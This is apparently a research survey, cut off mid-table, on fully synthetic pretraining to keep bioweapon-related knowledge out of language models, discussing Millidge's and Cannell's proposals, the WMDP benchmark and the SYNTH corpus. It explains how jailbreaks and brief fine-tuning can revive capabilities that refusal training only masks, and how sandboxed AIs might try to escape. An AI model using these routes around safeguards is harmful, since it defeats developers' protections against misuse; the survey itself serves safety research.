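# Training capable models on fully synthetic data to keep hazardous knowledge out

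## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Fully synthetic pretraining means training a language model from random starting weights only on text that models or programs have generated. Some researchers propose it as a safety measure. Most large models learn from scrapes of the public internet that are far too big for anyone to read, and they pick up whatever those scrapes contain, including material that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer who generated every document could, in principle, leave that material out. It is still unclear whether generating all the training data would let a developer decide what the model knows, and whether the model would be good enough to use.

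### How training puts knowledge into a model

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of setting them. A program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns facts as a by-product, without anyone entering them one by one, because they help it predict text. For example, it can continue the phrase "the capital of Mongolia is" more accurately if its weights somehow encode Ulaanbaatar.

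Researchers have a rough idea of where models store facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews work that locates them largely in the MLP layers, the blocks that process each token's internal representation on its own. The work it reviews also finds that models with more parameters recall facts better. Models recall a fact more reliably when the training text mentions it often, but *LMEnt* (2025), a toolkit for tracing a model's knowledge back to its pretraining text, shows that they learn some rare facts too. A model might therefore learn hazardous facts from a few stray documents.

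*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses the term "latent knowledge" for facts that a model stores in its parameters but does not reliably give in its single most probable answer. These facts appear when someone samples many answers.

Refusal training, the usual safeguard against misuse, changes how a model responds without necessarily removing the underlying facts from its weights. It is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The developer collects dangerous requests, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model on the pairs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in place and that a little more fine-tuning can revive. An attacker may not even need to retrain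 the model, because a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around refusals, may be enough. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives such attacks as a reason to remove the knowledge itself.

The problem is worst for open-weight models. A company that serves a closed model through its own interface can monitor its use and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines an open-weight model as a published file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts these models only several months behind the best closed ones. Because downstream users can remove any safeguard added on top of the weights, attention has shifted to what goes into the weights. The hope, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management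 Framework* (2026) puts it, is that no downstream user can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

### Removing text, rewriting it, or generating all of it

The most direct way to act on that hope is data filtering, which removes documents or tokens on a chosen subject before training begins. The developer picks a forget domain, the subject the model should not know, and treats everything else as the retain domain. Unlearning has the same goal but alters a model that has already learned both domains. Filtering is difficult because someone must find the offending text among hundreds of millions of documents, and any documents the filter misses stay in the training set.

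Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, proposes making only part of the training data synthetic. A language model reads every document in an existing corpus and scores it from 0 to 100 for some undesirable property, such as deceptiveness. The developer discards documents that score above a high threshold, and the language model rewrites those between that threshold and a lower one, keeping as much of their meaning as it can. Clarke estimates that running a model over all the data would cost about 4.3% of the training bill for a model like GPT-3, but did not train a model to test the method.

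Fully synthetic pretraining goes further and keeps none of the original text. Synthetic data is training text, or sequences of other kinds, that a model or a program produces. The model that generates the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually so that a small model can do much of what a large one can. A developer commonly gives the teacher a seed, a source passage such as an encyclopedia article, and asks for a textbook chapter or a set of exercises based on it. The student may therefore train on no human-written text, even though most of its training data is derived from such text. Procedural data is the furthest removed from human writing. It consists of sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as strings of correctly nested brackets, which have structure but carry no facts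 about the world.

A fully synthetic corpus is attractive for safety because, ideally, it contains only subjects that somebody chose to include, whereas filtering leaves in any subject that nobody finds. How closely practice matches this ideal depends on the seeds and the teacher, because a teacher trained on the open web has been trained on text about the forbidden subject and may generate more of it without being prompted to.

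### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the case for this approach in May 2024. Large amounts of synthetic text had helped recent small models improve markedly, and he saw training on such text as a cheap, implicit form of distillation. The falling price of running large models was also making it affordable to generate enough synthetic text for pretraining. Millidge therefore expected that over the next few years developers would train many models on a significant proportion of synthetic data, or perhaps on synthetic data alone, because it would make the models better. If he is right, developers would not have to sacrifice performance to get the safety benefit.

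The safety argument is that people design the pipeline that produces a synthetic corpus and can, at least in theory, audit it, whereas nobody really knows what is in a web scrape. The designers can leave out information that would enable misuse, along with examples of behaviour they do not want. Millidge argued that safety fine-tuning is short and often superficial, and that a jailbreak works by pushing the model out of the narrow range of behaviour that fine-tuning covered, back towards what it absorbed earlier. Millidge concluded that a model that never absorbed the dangerous material would be truly "un-jailbreakable", because a jailbreak would have no such material to bring out.

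He anticipated the objection that an attacker could continue the model's pretraining on the missing material. He answered that the attacker would already need to have enough of that material to teach it to the model, and so would gain nothing important from the model.

Millidge imagined that models would eventually be trained on a carefully ordered curriculum with little or no real human text, except perhaps in a final round of fine-tuning to adapt them to the real world. He called this "sim-to-real", a term from robotics, where engineers train a controller in simulation before adapting it to a physical machine.

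This account of why jailbreaks work fits well with the wrapper picture. Other steps, such as auditing, need more support than Millidge gives them. No team can read a trillion tokens of synthetic text, just as none can read a web scrape of that size, so it can audit only the recipe: the seeds, the instructions and the choice of teacher. Whether a clean recipe guarantees clean text is an empirical question. The last phase of training, on real data, is also a problem because somebody has to filter that data, which the synthetic corpus was meant to make unnecessary. The amount may be small enough to filter very carefully, but the guarantee no longer comes from having generated all the text.

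Millidge's reply about the attacker seems to conflate possessing documents with being able to use them. If the dangerous knowledge is a secret protocol, Millidge is right, since whoever has the protocol to train on can read it. But if the knowledge is scattered across several thousand published virology papers, a novice can download them without understanding them, and a model trained on them might supply the understanding the novice lacks. Millidge also assumes that the attacker needs roughly all of the missing data, when a tenth of it might be enough if a capable model can fill in the rest. O'Brien and colleagues argue similarly that giving a model a search tool probably adds little danger, because a person could run the same search directly. The same doubt applies there, since finding a paper is often easier than understanding it.

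### Cannell's simulated worlds

Millidge acknowledged a similar idea from Jacob Cannell, who wanted to control an AI's whole upbringing, not just the text it learns from. Cannell's post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, appeared on the forum LessWrong no later than 2011. It proposes raising a community of AIs inside a virtual universe where they believe they are human. Its designers put information into that universe only when they build it, and afterwards information can only flow out. The AIs would not try to escape because they would have no reason to think there was anywhere to escape to. Readers were unimpressed. One asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant and manipulative adult in the same way. Cannell replied that boxing an AI that knows about its makers is a different problem from boxing one that has no evidence of them.

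Cannell developed the idea in 2022 in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. Cannell calls the virtual universe a "simbox", a simulation for testing AI agent designs for both intelligence and altruism. The agents are generally born and die in the simulation. Their worlds are historical or fantastical, with knowledge limited to a level before modern technology. A system of magic replaces technology so that the designers can still see how inventive the agents are. The agents would lack even the words for computation and simulation.

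Cannell's purpose differs from Millidge's. He wanted to test, somewhere harmless, whether an agent would behave well after acquiring great power, not to keep weapons knowledge out of a finished product. The two proposals share a premise, which Cannell states in its strongest form when he writes that the capability of any real agent is "completely constrained by its training data". His example is a genius of von Neumann's calibre growing up in a village around 400 BCE, who would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. This is a good argument that ignorance keeps an agent contained, but it is equally good evidence that ignorance can make an agent much less useful. That does no harm in a test but would make a commercial model fail.

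Millidge thought a fantasy world went further than necessary and preferred a simulated world nearly identical to ours, with a few details changed. For example, peptide makers in the model's world might accept every order, while real ones run checks. A model that tried to exploit the false detail would reveal what it was doing. This scheme gives the model false beliefs, whereas the weapons proposal withholds knowledge, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

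### What counts as hazardous, and how researchers measure it

Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause mass harm. Researchers need questions to check whether a model has it, but a public exam on how to build a bioweapon would itself be a hazard. To address this, Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green covers general science that any model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. Yellow covers expert topics that border on red, such as reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses from their genetic sequence. Red covers truly dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for producing smallpox.

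The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, tests the yellow level with 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers looked for knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of something more dangerous. For example, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones, and a cyberweapon needs components such as a payload and a way to infect its target.

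Li and colleagues explain that a model that scores poorly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that scores well is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The inference from a low score depends on the model needing the yellow knowledge to reach the red. A developer who generates a corpus with WMDP's topics in mind could produce a model that scores poorly but can still reach the red knowledge another way.

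O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the multiple-choice biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore use two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other is a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options.

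Yellow knowledge is also useful. Viral vectors, which are among the biology topics, carry treatments in gene therapy. Deciding what the forget domain covers therefore means deciding which legitimate users will get a worse model, and generating the corpus from scratch does not make that decision easier.

### Four conditions

For the proposal to work, four things have to be true.

1. The model is capable. After training on synthetic text alone, it does useful work about as well as a model that learned from ordinary text.
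2. The hazardous knowledge is absent from the weights, and not merely hidden.
3. Nobody can rebuild that knowledge cheaply.
4. Its absence still makes a difference when people use the model with documents, search tools and other software.

The proposal requires a model that is capable but lacks hazardous knowledge. Either property is easy to get alone, since a model with random weights knows no virology and one trained on the whole web is capable, but generating synthetic text can compromise both. Training on the output of earlier models can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and rare content, and a teacher model that has the hazardous knowledge can pass it on. A model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from related sciences that the developer permits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among the unsolved questions whether, in practical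 settings, dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, and how much of that data it would take.

Durability is the amount of data and computation needed to restore the knowledge the developer kept out. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker may restore filtered information by fine-tuning. A sensible benchmark is the data and computation needed to train a comparable model from scratch. An attacker who needs that much gets no help from the released weights, while one who can restore the knowledge in an afternoon on rented hardware is barely hindered by the developer's precautions. Durability matters less for a closed model, because the company decides who may fine-tune it and on what data.

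Even if a model's ignorance is durable, it may not matter, because the model can use in-context knowledge, the information it reads in its prompt or through a search tool, without having any of it in its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives this as its main reservation about curating training data and recommends other layers of defence alongside curation. How much the reservation matters depends on the danger. A model that has never seen a particular fact may need to retrieve only one page, whereas hands-on laboratory skill may not be written down anywhere.

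Meeting the first of the four conditions makes the other three harder to meet, because a more capable model is better at inferring what its developers left out, needs fewer examples to relearn it, and can do more with any document a user gives it. Results from a small, weak model may therefore make the approach look more effective than it is.

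## How a fully synthetic corpus is made and what a model learns from it

The facts in a generated document can come from a source passage, the generating model's weights, or a program. A developer who wants to decide what the trained model knows has to control whichever of these supplies the facts, and some are much easier to inspect than others.

### Four ways to generate training text

The cheapest way to make a synthetic corpus is to rephrase existing web pages. A model reads a page and restates it, for example as a summary, so nearly all the facts come from the page. DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, found that plain summaries worked almost as well as Cosmopedia, an open collection of generated textbooks that is much more expensive to make. The company's own rephrased dataset, BeyondWeb, did better than either. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb beat an 8-billion-parameter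 model trained on the same number of Cosmopedia tokens. However, rephrasing gives a developer little extra control over content, because hazardous pages still have to be filtered out, and any that get past the filter may be clearer after rephrasing.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a method that finds pairs of related documents in an ordinary training corpus, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trains a model to generate the second from the first. The model then generates new documents from existing ones in the corpus. Each new document also draws on what the model learned from the rest of the corpus, so a developer can't identify everything that might appear in it by reading the original.

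Another option is to have a teacher model generate textbooks from memory. Microsoft trained its small Phi models mostly on text of this kind. One prompt in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) contains only a topic, a subtopic, some keywords and an instruction to write a long, detailed tutorial in the style of the how-to site wikiHow, so all the facts have to come from the teacher's weights. The list of topics gives a developer only a rough idea of what the teacher will generate. For instance, a chapter on vaccine manufacture could easily explain how to grow a virus.

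A developer can also ground the text in chosen seeds. Ideally, all the facts then come from the seed collection, which may be small enough to inspect. However, the generator may still add things it learned in its own training.

Procedural data needs no generator model, and a developer can read every line of the program that produces it. This makes the contents of the corpus completely predictable, but a developer who wants the corpus to include facts has to give the program a table of them.

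### How much a model can store

Programs that turn tables of facts into text are useful for measuring how much knowledge a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used one to write English biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The program draws these attributes at random from lists of known length, so the information in them is easy to calculate. A birth date with 12 × 28 × 200 possible values carries log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The 200 cities add 7.6 bits, the 300 universities 8.2, the 100 majors 6.6 and the 263 employers 8.0. The place of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. Each biography therefore contains about 47 bits, not counting the name.

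Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from random weights on such biographies. They calculated the least information a model must hold to predict the facts as accurately as it did, and divided that by the number of parameters. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The 2-bit figure held across model sizes, depths and several architectures. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings of bits, which have no patterns to generalise from. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both estimates and takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

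At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. But Lu and colleagues calculated that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

Even on the lower estimates of how much a model can store, a small model has plenty of room for hazardous knowledge. Suppose a forget domain contains 100,000 facts of 20 bits each. Those 2 million bits would fill about a million parameters, less than 0.2% of a 600-million-parameter model. What such a model stores depends mainly on which facts it sees and how often.

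Irrelevant text can also reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with every useful token, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures to it, but only 1.3 times less after 1,000. Putting a special token in front of the useful documents reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. This is an argument for small curated corpora, where a developer can repeat the chosen facts often and leave out the junk.

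It also suggests that repeated contamination is the most worrying kind. If the generator includes a hazardous fact once in billions of tokens, the student probably won't learn it, although models do learn some rare facts. But a generator that adds the same fact whenever a related seed comes up could repeat it hundreds of times.

### How PleIAs built SYNTH

SYNTH, a corpus from the French company PleIAs, is probably the best-documented attempt at grounded generation. PleIAs published a first version in November 2025, and *It's All Training* (2026) describes the corpus and the models in detail.

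The seeds are mostly Wikipedia articles. PleIAs started with about 50,000 "vital articles", which Wikipedia's volunteers have selected as the topics every encyclopedia should cover. It added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry after interim evaluations revealed gaps, for a total of 58,698. The pool also includes 3,727 Wikibooks pages, mainly on cooking, and 130 documents on recent events, AI research and the models themselves. The pipeline uses every section of the 10,000 most important articles, but only the opening summary of the other 40,000 vital ones. The seed segments total about 80 million tokens.

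A query model turns each seed passage into questions. PleIAs made it by fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. When the company prompted one large model with varied instructions instead, the questions converged on a few phrasings and formats. The pipeline therefore draws six constraints at random for each question: its type, its complexity, the kind of user asking, the language, the style, and the kind of response it should lead to. For one question in five, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. PleIAs reasoned that if every training question had a confident answer, the student model would learn to answer everything.

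A second fine-tuned model, the reasoning model, receives the question, the seed passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the pool. It generates a compressed step-by-step derivation, called a reasoning trace, and then an answer. Special symbols in the trace mark which claims are certain and which are doubtful. The second passage lets a single exercise connect facts from two articles. This complicates safety auditing, because an auditor who approves passages one at a time may miss what two of them reveal together.

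PleIAs trained its generators on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. This took 81,264 calls across all the tasks and produced 133 million tokens, more text than the seeds contain.

Other parts of the pipeline produce arithmetic problems, creative writing, editing exercises, multiple-choice questions, and questions accompanied by up to ten retrieved passages. These passages are Wikipedia text, so SYNTH contains some human writing, but the passages all come from the same pool of seeds. The corpus has 78 million rows and almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, about a thousand tokens for every seed token. PleIAs left out computer code because it would have needed a lot of extra infrastructure, according to the company's announcement of the first version, *SYNTH* (2025). Nobody had to search for code and remove it, and the safety proposal is meant to make hazardous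 knowledge just as easy to leave out.

### Auditing the seeds

Grounding makes an audit much smaller. The 80 million tokens of source text are roughly 60 million words, which would take 4,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is two years of full-time work for one person, or five weeks for a team of twenty. Reading the 80 billion tokens of output would take one person about 2,000 working years. One person could read the 58,698 article titles in two weeks, at five seconds each.

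Automatic screening is also easier on the seed articles than on the finished corpus. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand would flag about 78,000 rows of the corpus, but only about 60 seed articles. A team can check 60 articles by hand and discuss the difficult ones.

But an audit of the seeds would miss facts that come from the models that generated SYNTH. These models learned from web-scale data, so they can add background that a seed passage lacks, particularly in the reasoning traces. If a seed mentions that a toxin blocks nerve signals, a generator explaining the answer might also describe the mechanism using knowledge from its own training. For the creative writing tasks, the pipeline samples constraints independently of any topical seed, so there may be no passage to check the result against.

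The announcement, *SYNTH*, says that grounding lets readers trace every factual claim in the corpus back to an encyclopedia. *It's All Training* criticises earlier methods for letting generators introduce claims that their sources do not contain. Neither reports how often SYNTH's own text contains such claims. PleIAs could easily measure this, since it already splits its models' answers into single claims and compares them with Wikipedia, and it could do the same with a sample of a few thousand training rows.

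Until someone does that, the seeds give a reliable account of what PleIAs put in on purpose and an uncertain one of everything else.

### What the models can do

PleIAs trained four models from random weights on SYNTH alone, with no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Monad has 56 million parameters. Baguettotron comes in 350M (actually 321 million parameters), 600M (594 million) and mixture-of-experts (MoE) versions. The MoE version has 13.2 billion parameters but uses only about a billion for each token. All four models are very small by current standards.

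The 600M model averages 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice benchmarks (guessing among four options gives 25%) and 24.3% on 8 open-ended ones. The Baguettotron models trail Qwen3-0.6B, a web-trained model of similar size, by 4.7 points on multiple choice and 0.7 points on open-ended questions. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 36 trillion tokens, over 200 times the 158 billion that PleIAs used for the 600M model. Monad beats two web-trained models several times its size on the multiple-choice average.

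Results on individual benchmarks vary widely. Baguettotron matches or beats Qwen on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. But it scores 45% against Qwen's 53% on NuclearQA, a test of nuclear science, and does much worse on benchmarks that depend on broad knowledge of the web, such as the geoscience test GeoBench. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the 600M model gets 1.9% right. *It's All Training* attributes the weakness in broad knowledge to the limited range of seeds, and acknowledges that the seeds set a "hard ceiling" on what the models can know. A developer who uses seeds to keep hazardous knowledge out will also limit what the model can know about every other subject that the seeds cover poorly.

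To find out how much the data contributed, PleIAs trained two more models with the same 600M architecture on human-written text, one on Wikipedia articles and the other on educational PDFs. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers until PleIAs fine-tuned it on conversations and practice questions. The Wikipedia model then scored 26.1% on the multiple-choice benchmarks and 10.2% on the open-ended ones, and the PDF model scored 25.1% and 13.5%, all far below the SYNTH model's scores.

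The gap of 16 to 17 points is a strong result for the method, but it doesn't show that synthetic text conveys facts better than Wikipedia does, because it reflects several differences in training together. SYNTH contains billions of tokens of exercises in the format of the tests and reasoning derived from Gemini, whereas the fine-tuning for the other two models used about 0.2% of their training compute and included no reasoning traces. PleIAs also chose some of its seeds after seeing where earlier models scored badly.

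In a separate experiment, PleIAs trained the 600M model without the reasoning traces. It scored 41.8% on multiple choice, about the same as with the traces, and its factual recall differed by half a point on average. But it scored 9.1 points lower on TruthfulQA and 10 points lower on NuclearQA. The model seems to get its facts from the questions and answers, with the traces mainly helping it use those facts. PleIAs ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

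The company also tested how accurately the models recall their seeds. It asked each model about 500 seed topics, used another model to split the responses into individual claims, and checked every claim against the topic's Wikipedia article. A claim could be supported, contradicted or, if the article did not settle it, inconclusive.

| Model | Training tokens | Supported, as a share of supported and contradicted claims | Supported, as a share of all claims (average per topic) |
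|---|---|---|---|
| Monad (56M) | 180 billion | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| Baguettotron-350M | 200 billion | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| Baguettotron-600M | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 2 trillion | 82.9% | 38.3% |

The first percentage is the model's precision. Two of the web-trained mixture-of-experts models have slightly higher precision than Baguettotron-MoE, although *It's All Training* states that SYNTH models lead on both measures at every size. Baguettotron-MoE's advantage is clearer in the last column, where it leads after training on a hundredth as many tokens as OLMoE. However, the test favours models trained on SYNTH, because SYNTH covers all 500 topics in depth.

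### Topics outside the seeds

What these models know about topics that PleIAs left out matters more for the safety proposal. The company tested this using 600 of Wikipedia's "Good Articles", a quality grade that volunteers award. It excluded every vital article and every seed, and chose the 600 to match the original 500 in daily page views and in the share about people. It asked the same question about each one. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sorted the responses into attempts and abstentions, in which the model says it does not know the topic. For comparison, PleIAs gave the same test to OLMoE-1B-7B, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token as Baguettotron-MoE.

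| Model | Topics | Abstained | Precision when it attempted an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-MoE | 500 seed topics | 19.8% | 81.8% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 600 topics outside the seeds | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | the 302 of these whose titles never occur in SYNTH | 74.2% | 55.2% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 500 seed topics | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 600 topics outside the seeds | 7.2% | 81.1% |
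| OLMoE-1B-7B | the 302 of these whose titles never occur in SYNTH | 11.9% | 77.5% |

Baguettotron-MoE abstained on 20% of topics inside the seeds and 67% of topics outside them, and its precision fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE abstained on only 7% of the outside topics and kept 81% precision, presumably because its web data covered many of them. This is good evidence that the choice of seeds strongly affects what a model learns.

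Baguettotron-MoE's 62% precision on topics it never studied excludes inconclusive claims. In 199 attempts, it made 960 claims that the articles supported, 596 that they contradicted and 1,944 that they did not settle, so only 27% of its claims had support. OLMoE attempted 557 topics and made 10,581 supported claims, 11 times as many.

Some of the remaining 960 supported claims are probably guesses from the name. A model that has read about many battles can guess that a battle involved two armies, and it can often guess a language or country from the name of a person or song. Other claims may come from passing mentions, because Wikipedia articles often refer to one another. PleIAs searched the whole corpus for the 600 titles and found 298 of them at least once, with a median of 114 occurrences, though many of these matches are ordinary phrases or parts of other names. For the 302 titles with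 no matches, precision was 55%, but with so few attempts the difference from 62% could be due to chance.

Some of the supported claims could also have come from the web-trained generators. The title search does not distinguish titles that a generator introduced from those already in a seed. Running the same search on the 80 million tokens of seeds would help, because a generator must have supplied any title that appears in the output but not in the seeds.

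The 62% precision is an average over all claims, so it doesn't show which claims were correct. That matters little for ordinary encyclopedia topics, but a developer would want to know for hazardous ones. Correctly guessing that a pathogen is a virus wouldn't help anyone do harm, but a few correct details about how to grow it might.

The abstention rate is also hard to interpret because abstaining is partly a learned habit. One in five of SYNTH's questions trains the model to refuse, correct or hedge, and OLMoE was not trained on these questions. Some of the gap between 67% and 7% may therefore reflect this training rather than a difference in knowledge. The change within Baguettotron-MoE, from 20% to 67%, is more convincing because the model had the same training in both cases. Even so, a model can abstain on a topic it partly knows.

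The symbols for certainty in the reasoning traces raise the same issue. When symbols of doubt outnumber symbols of confidence, the share of supported claims drops from 0.50 to 0.41 for the mixture-of-experts model, and the Baguettotron models make 15 to 20% fewer claims. Monad, the smallest model, also makes fewer claims in these cases, but they are no less accurate than usual, so its doubt symbols are a poor guide to accuracy. To show that knowledge is absent, researchers would need tests that don't depend on how readily a model answers, such as multiple-choice questions or repeated sampling.

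### Adding a subject later

PleIAs showed how easily a developer can add specialist knowledge to a model that lacks it. It used the same kind of pipeline to turn about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text on telecommunications and about 90 million tokens of technical standards for mobile networks into about 460 million tokens of synthetic text. It then fine-tuned the 600M model on this text.

The model's accuracy on TeleQnA, a multiple-choice telecommunications test, rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. The share of its claims about the standards that were correct rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. Its score on 50 questions, graded out of 100 by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 27.8 to 67.8. Fine-tuning on only the 3 million tokens of Wikipedia material produced most of that improvement, raising the score to 58.7. The original model already had some knowledge of the subject, as its TeleQnA score shows, and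 part of the improvement may come from practice with the style of question.

This is attractive to a company that sells specialised models, but worrying for someone trying to keep a subject out of an open-weight model, because the 460 million tokens amount to 0.3% of the 158 billion in the model's original training. One pass over them would take about two and a half GPU-hours at the speed of that run. Generating them would take about 35 more, assuming the same GPU time per token as the main corpus. Anyone with the weights, a suitable set of documents and a few hundred dollars could do something similar for another subject.

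The experiment weakens Millidge's assumption that an attacker would need most of the missing data, because a generator can turn a modest collection of documents into a much larger training corpus. It does not show that hazardous knowledge would be as easy to add, since telecommunications standards are long, public and carefully written, while the useful details of weapons work may be scattered or unpublished.

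PleIAs also added tool calling in this way, which the original models could not do. After further training on 1.5 billion tokens, 70% of them synthetic examples of tool use, the 600M model scored 53.1% on a standard tool-calling benchmark. A developer who withholds tool use from a model to keep it away from search engines should therefore expect users to restore that ability.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

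*It's All Training* contains no test of hazardous knowledge, in the main text or the appendices. It reports a high safety score, but that score is for the text of its corpus, SYNTH. Propella-1, a model that annotates documents for quality and safety, gave SYNTH the same score as a corpus made entirely of Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia covers pathogens, toxins and explosives, so a corpus can get that score and still contain plenty of dual-use science.

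PleIAs was not trying to keep such science out. It added medicine and chemistry articles because its models were weak in those subjects, and its benchmarks include tests of medicine and cybersecurity. In the paper's checklist, the company marked the question about safeguards as not applicable, reasoning that the models are small and the sources encyclopedic. SYNTH therefore provides evidence about how well seeds control knowledge in general, but nobody has yet used it to test whether they can keep a dangerous subject out.

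A little evidence comes from Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that learned mostly from generated textbooks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to test an unlearning method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. Before any unlearning, it scored 53.3% on the biology questions of WMDP, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, and 33.4% on the cybersecurity questions. Zephyr-7B, a web-trained model more than five times its size, scored 64.5% and 44.5%.

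Phi-1.5 is generally less capable than Zephyr, so its lower scores don't show that synthetic training removed hazardous knowledge in particular. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, it scored 43.9% against Zephyr's 60.8%. Its margin above chance is about half of Zephyr's on MMLU but about 70% of Zephyr's on WMDP biology, so if anything it did better on biology than its general ability would suggest.

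However, the biology score may overstate Phi-1.5's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on those questions, so the model's knowledge may account for only a few points. The developers of Phi-1.5 also did not try to exclude biology, and a teacher model generated much of the training text from memory. The result shows only that using generated text does not by itself keep WMDP's subjects out of a model.

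Large open-weight models score much higher. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on WMDP biology and 76.5% on WMDP chemistry, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% and 73.3%. No model of comparable ability trained on fully synthetic data has a published score on either test.

Because PleIAs releases its weights, other researchers could already run WMDP on Baguettotron, preferably in the stricter versions that remove clues from the answer options. A low score from such a small model would mean little by itself. Researchers would learn more by training two versions of Baguettotron, one with the added medicine and chemistry articles and one without, and comparing their WMDP scores.

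## The cost in capability of training on synthetic text alone

The SYNTH models came close to a web-trained model of similar size on several benchmarks, although all of these models are small. In larger experiments, models trained without collected text could match ordinary ones at mathematics and code, but they knew fewer facts and were worse at predicting the full range of what people write.

### How the Phi series came back to the web

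Microsoft's Phi models are probably the best-known attempt to replace collected text with generated text. The idea grew out of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that was enough to teach a model with 10 million parameters to produce coherent English. In 2023, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues tried something similar for computer code in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They trained phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated by GPT-3.5 and 6 billion tokens of web data selected for "textbook quality", so six-sevenths of the training data came from the web. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark at the first attempt.

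In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues then moved from code to common-sense reasoning in ordinary language with Phi-1.5, which was trained mostly on generated textbooks. Its successor used more web text. Microsoft's *Phi-2* describes training data that combined synthetic lessons on science, daily activities and theory of mind with web pages filtered for educational value. For Phi-3, most of the training tokens in the first phase came from filtered web text, and synthetic text dominated only in the second.

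*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) gives two main reasons for using synthetic text. First, synthetic text is easier for a model to learn from because each token was generated from the ones before it. A person's written solution to a maths problem may open with the answer, which a model can't work out before it has seen the steps. Second, synthetic text can present facts in the format in which the model will need them. A model that has seen a fact only in forum posts may fail to produce it in a chat, and rewriting the fact in the style of a chat makes it easier to recall there.

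They also tested whether synthetic text was enough by training a 13-billion-parameter model on it alone, repeating each source more than 20 times. They trained a second model on equal shares of synthetic text and rephrased web pages ("web rewrites"). Neither model trained on unmodified web text. The table gives both models' scores in points relative to the 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3, which trained on both web and synthetic text.

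| Benchmark | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP (code) | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −14.8 | −7.7 |

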